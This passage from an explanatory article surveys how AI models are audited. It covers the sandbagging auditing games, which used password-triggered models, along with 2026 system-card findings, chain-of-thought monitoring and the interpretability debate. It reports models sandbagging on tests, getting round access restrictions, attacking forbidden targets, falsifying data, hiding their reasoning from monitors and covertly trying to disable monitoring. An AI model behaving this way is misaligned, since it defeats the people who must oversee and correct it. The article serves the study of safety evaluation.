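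The low scores for internal tools are therefore partly due to the agent's limited ability. A more capable agent might have understood the programming clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper software to matter less as agents improve. The results are good evidence about what a small agent can do with these tools, but weaker evidence about how much information the activations contain.

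### Models that hide what they can do

Behavioural tools did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a group led by the UK AI Security Institute set up the game with two teams. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

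The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, did badly unless the input contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the ability was still there. Cedar normally imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task, and its password was a string of rarely used symbols. Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges that involved software tools. Its password was a two-space indentation in the tool descriptions, instead of the usual four.

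The red team also gave three harmless models odd features to tempt the blue team into false accusations. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, with added layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes to detect deception in the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models and told the referee that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, although Yew behaved like the reference model. The rules rewarded high confidence, so the team probably exaggerated its suspicions.

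The probes had pointed to Cedar, which had higher deception scores across many tasks. After the game, the researchers confirmed that these scores fell when Cedar received its password. But the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also raised the scores, and the blue team had no good way to correct for that. The team checked its probes by telling the models to sandbag and seeing whether the deception scores rose. The scores from the probe on Oak's final layer didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe. It noticed the high scores on Cedar but gave them little weight in its verdicts because it still wasn't sure that the probes were detecting deception.

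In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained each model it had time for on a single correct answer to a test question, then checked how much the model's scores rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tasks, and the team became 96% confident that Cedar was sandbagging. The team also narrowly cleared Maple. It ran out of time before trying this training on Oak's hacking challenges and withdrew its correct accusation against Oak, so it ended up judging two of the five models correctly. The researchers later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points.

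Training of this kind requires access to the weights but no understanding of them, and the evidence is a change in the model's outputs, so it is neither interpretability nor ordinary behavioural evaluation. It is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Harmless Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on one example, so a higher score after training doesn't show that a model was holding back. A company that only wants to know how capable its model is can ignore this problem and use the higher score.

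The rules barred the red team from training models to fool the probes. Without that restriction, the blue team might have done worse. The study had only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game, so it can't show how often any of these methods would work.

### Planted faults and real ones

A fault that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour in each of their 56 models with a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. Julian Minder and colleagues had found that this kind of training changes only a small part of a model's activations, in a way that is easy to read. A fault that built up gradually over a long training run might leave no such trace.

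Planted sandbagging may be harder to find in one way than sandbagging a model chooses for itself. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to sandbag directly, so neither had to work out when or why to do badly, and an auditor had no such reasoning to read. A model that chose to sandbag might write down its plan, but it might also resist the single-example training that worked on Cedar. Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag because of their own goals.

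The auditors also know that they are taking part in a test. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, and allowing ten guesses made finding it easier. In practice, most models might not have the fault in question, which makes false positives a bigger problem. Suppose an audit flags 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. If ten models in 1,000 are faulty, it will flag nine of them, along with 99 sound models. A developer would be wrong to scrap a model on that evidence alone, but would have good reason to examine it more closely.

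### What developers' audits are based on

AI companies use some of the same methods before they release a model. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Readers of the 2026 cards can tell which conclusions come from behaviour and which from internal measurements.

Anthropic tried using interpretability methods in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also repeated some behavioural audits while steering the model's activations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. This finding required both internal access and behavioural testing, because Anthropic had to change the activations and then watch what the model did. The change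 might have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5 had found occasional reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability work indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This would matter for fixing the problem, since telling a model about a rule won't help if it already represents the rule and breaks it anyway. The behavioural finding is more secure because people can check the actions directly, whereas the finding about awareness depends on interpreting the activations correctly.

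Some conclusions rest partly on earlier audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. If the audit of Fable 5 missed something, the conclusion about Opus 5 could be wrong too.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of another Anthropic card. It points out that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as the one under test, so they may agree because they share its assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. The post claims that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

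OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies much more on behaviour. It concludes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and supports this with tests of what the two models do when they are blocked. After running into a warning or an access restriction, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems, with an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked that target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after the attack on Hugging Face, and warns that Astra's result doesn't show that it would respect every limit in real use.

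OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write the next turn. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it could come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and other tests in the card suggest that Astra's reasoning reveals less. This doubt applies less to the results on warnings and forbidden targets, because they concern what the models did.

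Outside testers were more cautious. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled out using it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a task where Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

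### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is a form of behavioural evaluation because it is an output, but it can show a plan that the final answer doesn't. Investigators relied on it to explain the Hugging Face attack. It is also much easier to read than activations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

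OpenAI's measurements suggest that reading a model's reasoning has become less useful. In a standard set of tests, a monitor that saw only Astra's reasoning was worse at detecting what Astra had done than a similar monitor was with Sol. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When it wrote as much as Sol, the gap mostly closed, though not in every test. In one set of health questions, text that the researchers had added to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave a different justification in its reasoning and didn't mention the added text.

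Astra can also control the style and content of its reasoning when instructed. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions on how to reason, such as alternating capital and small letters or avoiding certain words. In passages of 750 to 1,250 text fragments, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

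The mug example doesn't show that Astra can conceal long calculations, because recalling a name may not take any written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without writing anything down. That may not be reassuring for long, because Astra can do a much wider range of such tasks than earlier models could. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI's evidence doesn't justify its claim that Astra can't hide reasoning in this way. Failing to find hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than finding it would be.

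Sandbagging is the hardest case to detect because a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. A monitor that watches actions can often recognise serious sabotage. In one OpenAI test, Astra tried to carry out a secret task, such as disabling a monitoring system, while doing ordinary programming. It often got past monitors that read only its reasoning, but almost never past a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. That is one researcher's suspicion, and in most of the tests where Astra evaded monitors, it had been told to do so.

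OpenAI doesn't know why Astra controls its reasoning so well. It is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly, and quite confident that a change of architecture isn't the cause. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through some of the same layers more than once, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were still concerned about the architecture, though less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

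OpenAI writes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the results underline the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. It is investigating activation monitoring as one option. This would bring interpretability into work that has mostly relied on written reasoning until now, but the sandbagging game shows how hard it can be to know when to trust a probe.

### How much weight interpretability should bear

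Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that because developers don't design a trained model part by part, they can't easily rule out that it has learned to deceive people. Such a model might behave well whenever people are watching. He wanted interpretability to work like a medical scan, looking for a tendency to lie or seek power without relying on the model to display it. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei cited the hidden-objective game as an encouraging sign, since some of the successful teams had made good use of interpretability tools.

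Evidence since then suggests this goal is still some way off. AuditBench, which several Anthropic researchers co-wrote, found internal tools less useful than well-organised prompting, even for faults that may be unusually easy to read. In the 2026 system cards, Anthropic's measurements of model internals help to interpret the behavioural tests but don't replace them. Amodei's argument for a scan has become stronger, though, because Astra and other recent models often recognise tests, and their written reasoning is becoming less informative.

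Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that such a scan will ever be reliable enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from 2025, he argued that current tools capture only part of what a model computes and make mistakes about that part, so researchers who find no deception can't tell whether there is none or their tools missed it. He didn't think behavioural evaluation would be reliable either, since a capable model could recognise that it was being tested, so he favoured using interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

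Several layers help only if they fail in different cases. Two checks that each miss 10% of faulty models will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same ones. The sandbagging game offers some support for each possibility. The probes pointed to Cedar, which had fooled everyone who read its transcripts, while the transcripts and prompts raised some suspicion of Oak, where the final-layer probe failed. But Baobab's harmless habits led both methods to wrong results.

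Later in 2025, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would put less effort into fully reverse-engineering networks and more into problems where it could measure progress. It would also try simple methods before complicated ones. The AuditBench results support starting with simple methods, since simple prompting tools did best once a helper used them systematically. Astra makes this approach harder to apply, because reading a model's written reasoning is one of the simplest methods. Critics could also argue that a team that works only on measurable problems might never develop the deeper understanding needed to rule out deception.

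Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use, and that people shouldn't expect to compress a huge network into mechanisms they can understand. Lillicrap and Kording held a similar view of networks that recognise images. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended working from the top down, by finding and controlling broad patterns of activation that correspond to things like honesty, much as meteorologists study storms without tracking every molecule.

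Researchers have taken small networks apart, which shows that the original goal is achievable in some cases. But nobody has done the same for a large language model, so the criticism still has force. The top-down methods also have a mixed record. The deception probes in the sandbagging game followed an approach Hendrycks had helped develop, and they were arguably the blue team's best method before it could train the models. But in AuditBench, steering models towards honesty with a similar technique gave the worst overall result Sheshadri and colleagues report for any tool.
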